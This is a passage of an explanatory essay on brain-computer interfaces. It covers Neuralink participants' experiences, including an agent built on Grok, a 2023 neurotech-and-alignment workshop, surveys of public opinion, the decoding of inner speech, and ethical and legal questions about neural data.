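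The implant would be worth having only if the brain detected patterns that the program missed. Researchers could test this without surgery by sending a model's activations to a vest of vibrating points like the ones in Bach-y-Rita's chair. They could then see whether people who wore the vest caught more of the model's mistakes than people who had only the warning light.

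## What implant users report, and what experts and the public expect

No current brain implant connects its user to the inside of an AI model, but several people use their implants to assign tasks to AI programs. Their accounts describe things that trial results leave out, such as what they do with the device all day and what it is like to lose it. But people who volunteer for the first trial of a brain implant are unusual, and most of these accounts reached the public through the manufacturer or a journalist.

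### Noland Arbaugh's implant and its repair

In 2016, just after he finished college, Noland Arbaugh took a blow to the head at a lake and almost drowned. The accident paralysed him from the neck down. Vance's LIFE cover story describes the next eight years, when he was resigned at best and depressed at worst, and felt that he took from his family and gave nothing back. Then a friend told him about Neuralink's first human trial. He knew that the first implant would be the worst one the company ever made, but his main worry was how his mother would feel if something went wrong. He liked the idea of helping later patients, and liked the idea of becoming a cyborg even more.

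He got the implant on 28 January 2024 and was soon playing chess and video games with it. He has since gone back to school for a neuroscience degree, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink puts his use at more than 9,000 hours of recordings by 1 October 2026, according to The News International. That comes to about nine hours a day since the operation, although the implant may also have been recording while he wasn't using it.

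Arbaugh's implant nearly failed in its first months. In May 2024 Neuralink disclosed that some of the electrode threads had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and that his cursor control had become slower and less accurate. The company didn't give a percentage, but *2026 Annual Report*, a post by McGill in a personal newsletter, puts the share of displaced threads at up to 85%. Arbaugh told interviewers he had feared that his time with the implant was over.

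Neuralink's engineers left the threads in place and changed the software. The new version relied more on the combined activity of groups of neurons, which an electrode can still pick up after moving too far from any one cell to detect its spikes clearly. They also improved the program that turned the signals into cursor movements. His bit rate then rose above its earlier peak.

If 85% of the implant's roughly 1,000 electrodes stopped working, about 150 were left. Those were enough because steering a cursor takes only a few bits a second. A device meant to carry detailed thoughts would probably have much less capacity to spare. Arbaugh depended on the company for the repair, because neither he nor his doctors could have rewritten the software.

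### Starting an AI agent with an imagined phrase

In October 2026 Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant in the company's speech trial, building new features and testing them with him. He has ALS and can no longer move or speak unaided, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a Russian news report. When he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, an agent based on Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, takes control of his computer and carries out the task.

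Tesla Mag's summary of the company's 29 October post lists seven other features. The software now detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer needs a button to start and stop it. He phoned his wife using the synthetic voice, which goes straight into the call, and in one video he orders a coffee in a public place. He can also watch his brain signals on a screen, try several ways of imagining speech and keep the ones that produce the most activity.

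That last feature is a rare case of a user learning from seeing part of how the system works. He sees only the signals going into the decoder, not what the decoder does with them, so the display helps him produce clearer signals but doesn't show why a word came out wrong.

For someone who can speak, the Grok feature adds little beyond the ability to give instructions silently. Phones have responded to a spoken wake phrase for more than a decade, and the agent receives the same words either way.

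An agent adds much more for someone who can't speak or use their hands. If a task takes 30 clicks, the clicks alone take about 80 seconds at the 23 picks a minute that the man in Card and colleagues' trial made with a cursor. Asking for the same thing in a ten-word sentence at his 56 words a minute takes about 11. In this example, the person saves time by sending less information, about 50 bits for the sentence instead of up to 230 for the clicks, and the agent works out the rest. An agent would save as much effort for someone who typed the sentence with an eye tracker. Neuralink, however, presents the agent as a first glimpse of what a faster link would allow.

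Errors are more serious when a user delegates tasks to an AI agent. The Russian report says that one participant in the trial reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. If errors fell at random, about 55% of ten-word instructions would contain no errors (0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55). A listener can ask about a strange word, but an agent might send a message or pay a bill before anyone notices the error. Neuralink also tested quicker ways to correct errors, but Tesla Mag's summary doesn't mention the participant confirming an instruction before Grok acts on it.

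Nobody outside Neuralink can judge how well these features work. The company didn't name the participant, and CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) points out that the features are prototypes tried by one person, with no published data on how accurately the system recognises commands. Even if the system works perfectly, it won't show the participant why Grok did what it did.

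### Who is speaking

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant and the first with ALS, uses the chatbot Grok to write. According to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*, a 2025 German report, Grok suggests ways for him to continue a conversation and drafted some of the answers he posted on X when he invited questions about his implant. He told one person that he was typing directly from his brain. Another person remarked on his fluent wording and punctuation.

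Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who studies the ethics of brain implants, described the problem to t3n as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Smith could choose one of three drafted replies with 1.6 bits of information, however long the replies were. This makes him much faster, but his readers can't tell which thoughts he had before he saw the drafts.

Before the operation, Smith used an eye tracker, which works poorly in sunlight. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* reports that he can now talk outdoors, and that he has been to one of his children's soccer games and given a talk to young people at his church. His reasons for preferring the implant have little to do with bit rate, and a laboratory comparison of cursor speeds wouldn't show the advantage of being able to use it outdoors.

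Other participants sound just as pleased. Jon Noble, a 42-year-old British army veteran paralysed below the neck, wrote after 100 days that he couldn't imagine life without the implant, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). Sebastian Gomez, a London medical student, called the implant a "new piece of hope" in an interview quoted in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Tesla North reports that Gomez uses it for up to 17 hours a day, to study for exams and annotate papers.

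There is no reason to doubt that these people value their implants, and their accounts show how much an implant can mean to someone. But we can't tell from them how often users are disappointed. Smith got into the trial after what he called a campaign of shameless self-promotion, and Musk phoned to wish him well the day before his surgery. Noble and Smith both told their stories on X, which Musk owns. A participant who regretted the operation would have less reason to post about it, and Neuralink would have no reason to feature them.

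### What a daily user wants improved

In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, Casey Harrell, the man with ALS in Card and colleagues' trial, describes daily life with his implant. He used it to write his share of the article. Each morning his wife starts the computers, cleans the skin around the connectors on his head and plugs in the cables. He mentions that she does a lot of unpaid work. After about five minutes of calibration he can talk, and he spends the day on email, messages, video meetings and part-time consulting. He says he can do everything a normal computer user does, only slower.

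His daughter matters most to him. She is seven and can't remember a time when he could talk to her naturally. Before the implant, he needed a nearly silent room and someone to translate, and even then he could get across only a tiny part of what he wanted to say. Now he can read to her and join in when her friends are noisy. He finds his routine with the device a little boring to describe, and takes that as a sign that it works.

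He wants the system to be portable, to be wireless so that nobody has connectors sticking out of their head, and to turn brain signals into a voice without producing text first. He doesn't ask for a closer connection to AI, and none of these changes requires a higher bit rate, although the last would shorten the delay before others hear him.

Harrell wrote the article with a researcher who helped build the system, and he had worked for years as a climate advocate, so he is used to making a case in public. Still, he complains about specific faults, which makes his praise easier to believe. He says he accepted brain surgery because someone with ALS has "a different calculation of risk", and because he expected to lose his livelihood and his contact with society if he lost his voice completely.

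Kögel, Jox and Friedrich found a similarly practical attitude when they interviewed a small group of BCI users for *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020). The users saw themselves as actively operating a technology that let them take part in social life and affected how they defined themselves.

### Losing an implant

A woman with epilepsy went much further than Harrell and came to regard her implant as part of who she was. She took part in an Australian trial of a device made by NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, a program estimated how likely a seizure was, and a handheld unit showed the estimate as a red, white or blue light. A red light meant the risk was high, and she could then take medication or get somewhere safe.

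For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six participants in the trial. The woman, whom they call Patient 6, said the device had become part of her and that she had found herself with it. Then the company ran out of money and surgeons removed the implants, though she and her husband had tried to buy hers. Afterwards she grieved for it and felt that she had lost herself.

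The device's three lights gave her at most log₂3 ≈ 1.6 bits each time she looked. It didn't write anything into her brain or show her why a seizure was likely. So a person can feel joined to a machine over a very slow connection, without understanding what the machine is doing. This counts against Musk's argument that a slow link keeps people and AI separate. It supports advocates of merging on one point, since it suggests people can come to treat a program's output as their own. But her device predicted events in her own brain and was meant to help her. She would have been in a much worse position if she had felt as close to a program with other aims.

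Her reaction wasn't typical of the six. Some of the others were distressed by the device and felt they had less control over their lives, so the technology can affect a person's sense of self for better or worse. All six volunteered to be interviewed, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to volunteer. One of the researchers, Mark Cook, had also led the trial.

Second Sight's customers lost support for implants that were still in their bodies. The company made the Argus II, which stimulated the retina through 60 electrodes so that blind people could see flashes of light and make out simple shapes. More than 350 people worldwide received a Second Sight implant. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020.

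IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that one user's processing unit broke when it fell, and Second Sight could no longer replace it. Another user needed a brain scan, but his doctors couldn't get the information they wanted from the company about whether an MRI was safe with the implant. The magazine was looking for people whose devices had become obsolete, so its cases are as selective as Neuralink's, but skewed toward bad outcomes. They still show that a working implant can become useless for business reasons. An implant that connects someone to an AI would also depend on the company running the AI, which could change or withdraw the model.

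### Six approaches ranked by 16 specialists

In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and other specialists met for two hours to consider how neurotechnology could help with AI alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists the six approaches they identified. The last column of the table is based on its descriptions of them.

| Approach | What it would do | Would it help a person understand an AI? |
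|---|---|---|
| Extracting human knowledge | Use brain recordings to teach AI what people value | No, the AI learns about people |
| Enhancing people | Make safety researchers more capable, for example by linking their brains | Indirectly |
| Studying how people form values | Train AI to form values in a similar way | Only if it made the AI think more like people |
| Cyborgism | Interleave human and AI thinking | Possibly |
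| Whole brain emulation | Run a copy of a human brain on a computer | Indirectly, if the copies did safety research |
| Reward signal | Use brain responses as feedback for training AI | No, the AI learns about people |

The participants ranked the approaches by how quickly the technology could arrive, how feasible it was and how much it would help. The approaches they ranked as most helpful were generally also the slowest and least feasible. Cyborgism was the exception, because participants expected it to be slow and difficult but not proportionately helpful. Of the approaches in the table, it is the closest to the merge that Musk and Altman describe and the most directly concerned with following an AI's reasoning.

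The definitions made each question conditional. Participants ranked approaches by how much they would help if they were guaranteed to succeed, by how feasible they would be if good enough devices and AI methods existed, and by speed if neuroscience went very well. This keeps the questions separate, but the rankings don't show how much good an approach is likely to do by a certain date, which is what an investor or a government would want to know. Combining the ranks wouldn't show this either, because the first-placed approach could be a hundred times better than the second or only slightly better.

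Each ranking also came from only a handful of people, because participants split into groups of their own choosing and each group ranked the approaches on one question. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers quickly filled in those ranks themselves. With only six approaches ranked, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The organisers called the post preliminary.

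The attendees worried that the hardware would arrive only after AI had become as capable as people in every area. Their pessimism is somewhat more convincing because they came out of an interest in neurotechnology, so one would expect them to be too hopeful about it. AI has also advanced quickly since they met.

One reader objected to the low ranking for cyborgism, arguing that the category includes ordinary software that helps researchers work faster and that developers can build, sell and test quickly. That is a good argument for such software, but it weakens the case for implants, since researchers would get these benefits without them.

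### Public opinion

Surveys have asked different questions about brain chips and related devices. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) and *AI and Human Enhancement*, based on a November 2021 survey, asked Americans whether they would want a brain chip themselves. In 2024, after Arbaugh's operation, YouGov asked whether people would consider one. Frascaria, Festic and Latzer's *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (2026) surveyed Swiss internet users about a broad group of devices that included BCIs, implanted microchips and wearables. According to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked about devices that need no surgery.

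| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2016 | 4,726 US adults | Want a chip for much better concentration and information processing? | 32% yes, 66% no |
| Pew, 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Want a chip to process information better? | 20% yes, 78% no |
| YouGov, 2024 | Residents of 17 markets | Consider having a chip in your brain? | 20% yes |
| Frascaria and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000 Swiss internet users | Intend to use cyborg technology? | 2.4% high intention |
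| Frascaria and colleagues, 2025 | 1,078 Swiss internet users | The same | 2.0% high intention |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2026 | 500 US consumers | Interested in brain sensing without surgery, for sleep, focus or mood? | 39% yes |

Pew's surveys seem to show that Americans became less willing to get a brain implant between 2016 and 2021. The 12-point fall is too large to be due to chance in samples of that size, but the wording also changed. The 2016 question described a "much improved" ability and the later one only better processing, so the smaller benefit may explain some of the fall.

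Most people had little to base an answer on. In 2021, 5% of Americans said they had heard a lot about the idea and 32% a little, while the rest had heard nothing or gave no answer. Even among those who had heard of it, 55% called widespread use a bad idea for society and 19% a good one.

Their answers depended heavily on what the implant was for. Of those asked, 77% favoured using implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured treating age-related mental decline. Support fell to 32% for turning thoughts into text and 25% for searching the internet by thought, the use closest to a link with AI. The question about text included no mention of users who can't speak. Harrell is one such user, and a question describing his case would probably have drawn support closer to 77%.

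In 2021, 59% of Americans also said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Alec Tyson of Pew told Fortune (2022) that people were more open to a technology they could control. This kind of control fits a device like Arbaugh's better than the merge Musk described, in which the AI's contributions would feel like the person's own thoughts and there might be no clear moment to switch it off.

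The Swiss surveys are weak evidence that such devices are spreading. The share of people who called themselves current users rose from 5.1% to 8.9% in two years, but some of those who named their device listed pacemakers or cochlear implants, although the question excluded medical devices. The group that Frascaria and colleagues label Convinced grew from 11.1% to 13.7%, but people with medical devices probably inflate that group too, since its members averaged 6.1 on a seven-point scale where 7 meant a current user. The change in the sizes of the three groups could also have been chance (p = 0.06). Two-thirds of those asked in 2025 said they didn't know about the technologies.

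Andreessen Horowitz's 39% is the most favourable result and the easiest to misread. With 500 people, the margin of error is about four points either way. More importantly, interest in a headband that tracks sleep requires no commitment and is weak evidence of interest in implants. The firm also invests in technology companies, so it has an incentive to find demand. In a separate question, 29% said they would use a device controlled by thought.

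Pew also asked Americans in 2021 what would happen if many people had chips that helped them process information. Most (62%) expected people to become more productive at work, but only 24% expected them to make better decisions. Another 42% expected no real difference in decisions, and 31% expected worse ones. Few respondents had heard of the technology, so they were guessing.

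## Ethical objections and the law on neural data

Even if a brain implant worked perfectly, people could have good reasons to refuse it or to want laws restricting it. Burwell and colleagues analysed 42 articles on the ethics of BCIs. Safety came up most often, in 24 articles, followed by justice in 20 and privacy and security in 19, but the articles offered few concrete recommendations. Linking people to AI adds to these concerns, because a device that only reads the brain sends information about the person to the computer and the company that runs it, but gives the person no new information about the computer.

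### Whether a speech implant can pick up private thoughts

Speech implants record from the cortex that controls the mouth. If the words people say silently to themselves also appear there, an implant might reveal things its user never meant to share. This looked unlikely in 2023, when *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* judged that imagined speech probably takes a separate route through the brain that largely avoids the speech-motor areas.

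Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found otherwise. They worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex, including the woman in Willett and colleagues' trial and the man in Card and colleagues'. Each person attempted to say seven short words, imagined saying them, listened to them and read them silently. A simple program then tried to identify each word from the brain recordings. Guessing would have been right 14% of the time. For the woman with ALS, the program was right 98% of the time when she tried to say the words aloud and 73% when she imagined saying them. For a woman who had had a stroke, it did better on words she heard (92%) than on words she tried to say (80%). An imagined word produced much the same pattern of activity as an attempted one, but weaker.

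The researchers then decoded whole imagined sentences as the participants produced them. They trained the decoder on up to an hour of each person's imagined speech and on older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14% of words wrong for the man with ALS, and 24% and 33% for the two other people who tried it. The man's error rate on a vocabulary of that size had been 0.4% when he attempted to speak. With 125,000 words, the error rates for two people ranged from 26% to 54%. The participants still preferred imagining the words to attempting to say them, because it took less effort.

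The participants had agreed to imagine all of these words. To look for inner speech that nobody had asked for, the researchers had the woman with ALS memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. People often remember a sequence like this by repeating the words to themselves. The program could identify each of the three directions from her speech cortex better than chance. It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the movements drawn as a line, which she could remember as a picture. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows in words than when they asked her to remember them as pictures. The woman who had had a stroke showed a weaker version of the effect.

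The man with ALS and the woman who had had a stroke also counted coloured shapes on a grid, without being told how to count. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during each trial. When the decoder used the ordinary large-vocabulary language model instead, it output an average of 0.45 number words per trial for the man and 2.0 for the woman, compared with 0 and 0.09 when they imagined unrelated sentences.

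Free thought was much harder to decode. Participants either thought about something, such as a favourite film quote, or tried to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words in the first case, but mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they couldn't tell whether the phrases matched what the person had been thinking. So the implants picked up fragments of unintended inner speech, but no one has decoded a complete private thought this way.

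A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined speech better than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might reveal some imagined speech by accident. Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. One uses a difference in overall brain activity between trying to speak and only imagining it, which they found in all four participants, including a man who can move only his eyes. They trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. In tests on recorded data, it produced very little output during imagined speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before.

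The other method keeps the decoder locked until the user imagines saying a keyword. In live tests with the woman with ALS, the system correctly detected whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time, which is consistent with one error in 80 attempts. At 50 attempts a day, that would be four or five errors a week. Only one person was tested, so the true error rate could be several times higher.

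Both methods protect users from accidents, but not from whoever runs the software. A company could remove the password. Because the electrodes pick up imagined speech even when the decoder is locked, the company could also use recordings of it to train a more accurate decoder.

### What companies do with brain recordings

Consumer headsets are a more immediate problem because many more people already use them. They detect patterns linked to sleep or attention from a few sensors on the scalp, but can't decode sentences. The objection is that companies use the recordings for purposes other than the one people shared them for.

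According to Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*, a Romanian report on an investigation by Science, the Canadian company Interaxon trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of brain recordings from people who used its headbands. Interaxon's privacy policy hadn't explicitly mentioned this use, and the company changed the policy after the journalists asked about it. Of the 57 companies selling such devices that the journalists examined, four had no privacy policy, and another 11 had policies that covered only visitors to their websites.

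Interaxon replied that it had removed names and email addresses. That lowers the risk to any one person, but it doesn't give people a say in how companies use their recordings, and once a model has trained on a recording, it is very hard to remove. There is a strong incentive to collect more recordings. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) quotes the neurotechnologist Grégoire Courtine as saying his team intends eventually to pool people's brain data in the cloud and train a "brain GPT".

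Neural decoding can harm people even when it is inaccurate, because others may act on the result. Gordon and Seth imagine someone who can't get credit because a program misread an intention to gamble. In *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech*, Alegre describes a more serious real case, in which an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murder in 2008 after a brain test supposedly showed she had direct knowledge of the crime. She later got bail while she appealed, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled against using such techniques in criminal trials.

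### Who wrote the sentence, and who answers for it

When a language model completes part of a message, the person may send words they didn't choose. One could argue that they are therefore not the message's author, and that it's unfair to hold them to it. Bradford Smith's replies on X, some of which Grok drafted, are a mild example.

The best reply is that people have always adopted words that others wrote. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's text is responsible for it, because they could have refused to read it. On this view, someone is the author of a sentence if they understood and approved it, whatever its origin. This seems to me to describe what we normally expect from speakers, and it explains why confirmation matters so much for implants.

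Asking the user to confirm each instruction adds little burden. By the earlier estimate for Neuralink's speech trial, about 45% of ten-word instructions would contain an error. If the user checked every instruction and could reject the wrong ones as reliably as Kunz and colleagues' system detected the password, only about 0.6% (0.45 × 0.0125) would be both wrong and carried out. This assumes that the user notices every error. Voice systems that speak within a fraction of a second leave no time for the check.

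Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody can tell what went wrong. Suppose an implant user's computer sends an insulting message. He may have meant it, the decoder may have misread him, or an AI agent may have added the insult. The maker seems responsible for a decoding error, much as a carmaker is for faulty brakes, but the user might blame the decoder for an insult he meant. A log of the decoded words, the AI's suggestions and the user's confirmations would usually show which had happened. It would also record in detail what he considered saying and rejected, which would make the privacy problem worse.

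Opaque decoders make it hard to prove that an engineer was careless, since engineers often can't say why the decoder chose a particular word. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, avoid part of this difficulty by counting software as a product and not requiring an injured person to prove negligence. They cover harms such as injury and damaged property, but not a ruined friendship or a lost job.

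Gordon and Seth also raise the opposite worry, drawn from the philosopher Michael Sandel. If an implant reliably did what its user wanted and made them far more capable, other people might hold them to a much higher standard and accept fewer excuses. That might be fair to someone who chose the implant freely.

Some critics object that an implant could change who a person is. Burwell and colleagues report the reply that patients tend not to worry about this, because illness has already changed their identity so much. That reply doesn't apply to healthy buyers. Gordon and Seth think the seriousness of the objection depends partly on whether the person endorses the change on reflection, but they note that the implant itself might have produced the wish to change.

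### Pressure at work

Musk argues that people need implants to keep pace with AI. If that were true, employers would have a reason to prefer workers who have them, and agreeing to surgery would no longer be a free choice.

A simplified example shows how pressure to get an implant could build. Two equally good workers compete for a promotion worth 20 points, and the money, pain and risk of an implant amount to a loss of 6 points. With no implants, each has an even chance and expects 10 points. If only one gets an implant, that worker wins and ends up with 14, while the other gets nothing. If both do, each expects 10 − 6 = 4. Each worker does better with an implant whatever the other does, so both get one and end up worse off than if neither had.

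The result changes if the implant also makes people more productive and they keep the gain. If each worker gained 8 points that way, both would end up with 12 instead of 10. So the strength of the objection depends on how much of an implant's benefit comes from outdoing other people.

For now, the pressure to get an implant is hypothetical, because an able-bodied person can type about as fast as the best speech implants produce words. Pressure to wear a headset is more realistic. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break. In August 2026, companies, lawmakers and unions in California were competing to shape the rules for using such data.

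The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted a citizens' jury of 20 people about neural data in March 2026. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that the jurors supported tracking drivers' fatigue but strongly opposed monitoring employees' focus. They feared that a "normal" range of brain activity would penalise older and neurodivergent workers, and they doubted that anyone could really opt out when their boss was asking. The jury was too small to represent the country, but its members had heard from experts and discussed the subject, unlike most people who answer surveys about brain chips.

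Workers already have to use phones and computers, but they can leave a phone at the office, whereas removing an implant takes another operation. A ban on implants would stop people who want them, but a rule could instead forbid only employers from asking for them.

### Who could afford an implant

If implants raised earnings, those who could afford them first would pull ahead and could spend the extra money on better implants. If an implant added one percentage point a year to someone's income growth, after 30 years they would earn about 35% more than an otherwise identical person without one (1.01³⁰ ≈ 1.35).

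Falling prices, the usual answer to concerns about unequal access, may not be enough. Gordon and Seth accept that prices often fall, as they did for mobile phones, but note that many people still don't have a laptop, and that an early lead could become permanent if it kept producing further advantages. The comparison with phones is also weak because an implant requires surgery, which doesn't get cheaper the way chips do, although surgical robots might help.

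Users would adapt to the way their implants work, so if everyone had a cheap implant and most relied on the same few AI models, people might come to think more alike. Gordon and Seth cite evidence that mixed groups solve problems better than uniform ones. They also give a reason to doubt that thinking would converge, since people who learn a second language keep their first. But an implant, unlike language study, might change someone's habits of thought without their noticing.

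Burwell and colleagues note that medical regulation makes consumer devices a better business than medical ones for some companies, which could leave fewer devices for the disabled people who need them most.

### Hacking and manipulation

Researchers call unauthorised access to a brain device "brainjacking". An attacker could steal recordings from an implant that only reads brain activity, or use it to send messages in the user's synthetic voice. If the implant also stimulates the brain, the attacker could cause pain or a seizure. Gordon and Seth also worry that an attacker could implant intentions, and cite experiments from the 1930s in which the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' brains and made them want to move. A vague urge to move is much simpler than a plan, but it shows that stimulation can affect what people want as well as what they feel.

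Security flaws have already been found in implants. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because an attacker nearby could have reprogrammed them. There were no known reports of harm. Since 2023, companies that want to sell a connected medical device in the US have had to show the FDA how they will deal with such flaws.

One protection is a circuit that limits the stimulation current whatever the software commands, which would prevent the most dangerous attacks, though not theft or impersonation. Shutting off remote access altogether would be safer still, but it would also block software updates. Neuralink restored Noland Arbaugh's cursor control by changing the software, and security fixes require updates too.

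A company could manipulate people who use a brain-computer interface without breaking into the device. If it could see how they reacted to each message, it could choose the words and timing that worked best on them. Social media companies already do something similar with clicks. Gordon and Seth think the skull may still matter as a boundary because there is no further boundary behind it. Reactions in the brain are also harder to hide than clicks.

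### Dependence on a company with an AI to sell

An implant user relies on the manufacturer for repairs, software and spare parts for as long as they keep the device. The epilepsy patient whose implant surgeons removed, and Second Sight's customers, lost that support when the manufacturers ran out of money. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural implants. Companies could provide for this by setting money aside when they sell each device, or by agreeing to hand over the software and designs if they close, but the charter can't force them to do either.

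The conflict of interest is greater when the company behind the implant also sells the AI. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, and Neuralink's agent runs on Grok, which Musk's AI company makes. Such a company would have reasons to steer users to its own model, collect their recordings as training data, and make the suggestions that earn it the most. Musk and Altman both warn that people may lose out to AI unless they merge with it, while they build AI and back the companies that would sell the brain-computer interfaces.

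The warnings could still be true even though those making them have interests at stake, and a single company may well make a better product by designing the implant and the AI together. The remedy would be to let users choose their AI model, as they can choose a web browser, and to keep brain recordings out of the AI company's training data unless the user agrees.

In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argued that protecting each person's data would not be enough. Its statement, *Governing neuro-AI*, covers devices, models, cloud services and business practices together, because such combined systems could infer people's mental states and influence them in a continuous loop. The group acknowledged that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed.

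### Whether implants could entrench a totalitarian state

Jack Rafferty has argued that BCIs could make a totalitarian state much harder to end. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Even the most repressive states have had trouble knowing who was disloyal, because people can keep their opinions to themselves until it is safe to act.
2. A device that reads the brain could expose disloyalty before anyone acts on it.
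3. A device that writes to the brain could punish disloyalty or suppress it.
4. A state that could do both might never face an effective opposition.

A state wouldn't need to operate on everyone to keep power with brain implants. Implanting soldiers, police and senior officials might be enough, since few regimes fall while all of them stay loyal. If people had already got implants to keep their jobs, the state could take over those devices. These possibilities weaken the objection that a state able to force brain surgery on its whole population is already in full control, and that phones and cameras are cheaper.

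The second step has the weakest evidence so far. Kunz and colleagues trained their decoders with each person's cooperation, and the decoders produced mostly gibberish from free thought. One woman gave a weaker signal when she remembered arrows as pictures than when she used words, so people might learn to hide some of what they think.

However, poor accuracy might not stop a ruthless government from testing its officials for disloyalty. Suppose a test is right 95% of the time, and one official in 1,000 is disloyal. Among 100,000 officials, it would flag 95 of the 100 who are disloyal and 4,995 who are not, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be disloyal. A fair court would reject the test, but a dictator might dismiss all 5,090 people anyway.

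Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of this scenario. It requires technology that may never exist, but the harm could last for generations, which is a reason to limit governments' use of brain data before the devices become widespread.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No country has a complete set of rules for neural data. The main ones in force or under discussion are these:

| Where | Rule | Status in late 2026 |
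|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology | Adopted in November 2025, not binding |
| Chile | Constitutional protection for brain activity | In force since 2021, applied by the Supreme Court in 2023 |
| Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | Privacy laws that cover neural data | In force |
| United States | SECURE Data Act and MIND Act | Proposed |
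| European Union | General data-protection law and the AI Act | In force, with no separate category for neural data |

UNESCO's Recommendation has the broadest scope. It applies to neural data and also to data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone uses them to infer a mental state. Use at work must be strictly voluntary, with workers opting in and free to opt out at any time, and employers must consult them first. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the Recommendation also asks states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement. Such a ban would address the objection about pressure at work, but only in countries that write it into their own law.

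Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over how it stored his recordings. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The company had argued that it could use anonymised data for research, but the court held that it needed Girardi's specific consent to do so. The order covered only his data, and the wider practice continued. Mediafax reports that Emotiv has acknowledged using recordings from its customers, among other sources, to develop an AI model of the brain. After questions from Science, the company updated its policy to say that it uses anonymised data with users' consent.

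In the United States, Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* counted ten states that had drafted laws on neural data and four that had passed them. HeadTopics' *Neurodatos*, a Spanish article, names the four as Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Gordon and Seth wrote that Minnesota, which is not among the four, had enacted one with criminal penalties.

State laws differ in which neural data they cover. Colorado's covers biological data, including neural data, only when someone uses it or intends to use it to identify a person, so it might not apply to a company that estimated customers' moods from neural data without trying to identify them. California's law covers signals from the nerves in the limbs as well as the brain, so it would apply to a wristband that reads nerve signals, while Connecticut's is limited to the brain and spinal cord. California's law also excludes information inferred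 from data that isn't neural, such as a mood guessed from a video of someone's face.

That exclusion illustrates an argument about whether the law should regulate neural data by its source or its use. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) favours rules based on use, which it argues would protect basic researchers without halting research. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive* (2026) gives an example that supports this approach, in which a device records a signal, one program classifies the wearer as distracted, and another rates them unsuitable for a job. Someone who agreed to the recording hasn't necessarily agreed to these inferences, so the law may need to require separate consent for them.

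The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat people's neural data unfairly or deceptively. But it proceeds case by case and can't regulate medical devices (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, 4 November 2026). At that point, the US still had no comprehensive federal privacy law. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would create one and replace the states' privacy laws. It would let people see and delete their data but not sue companies themselves (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The MIND Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend how to protect it.

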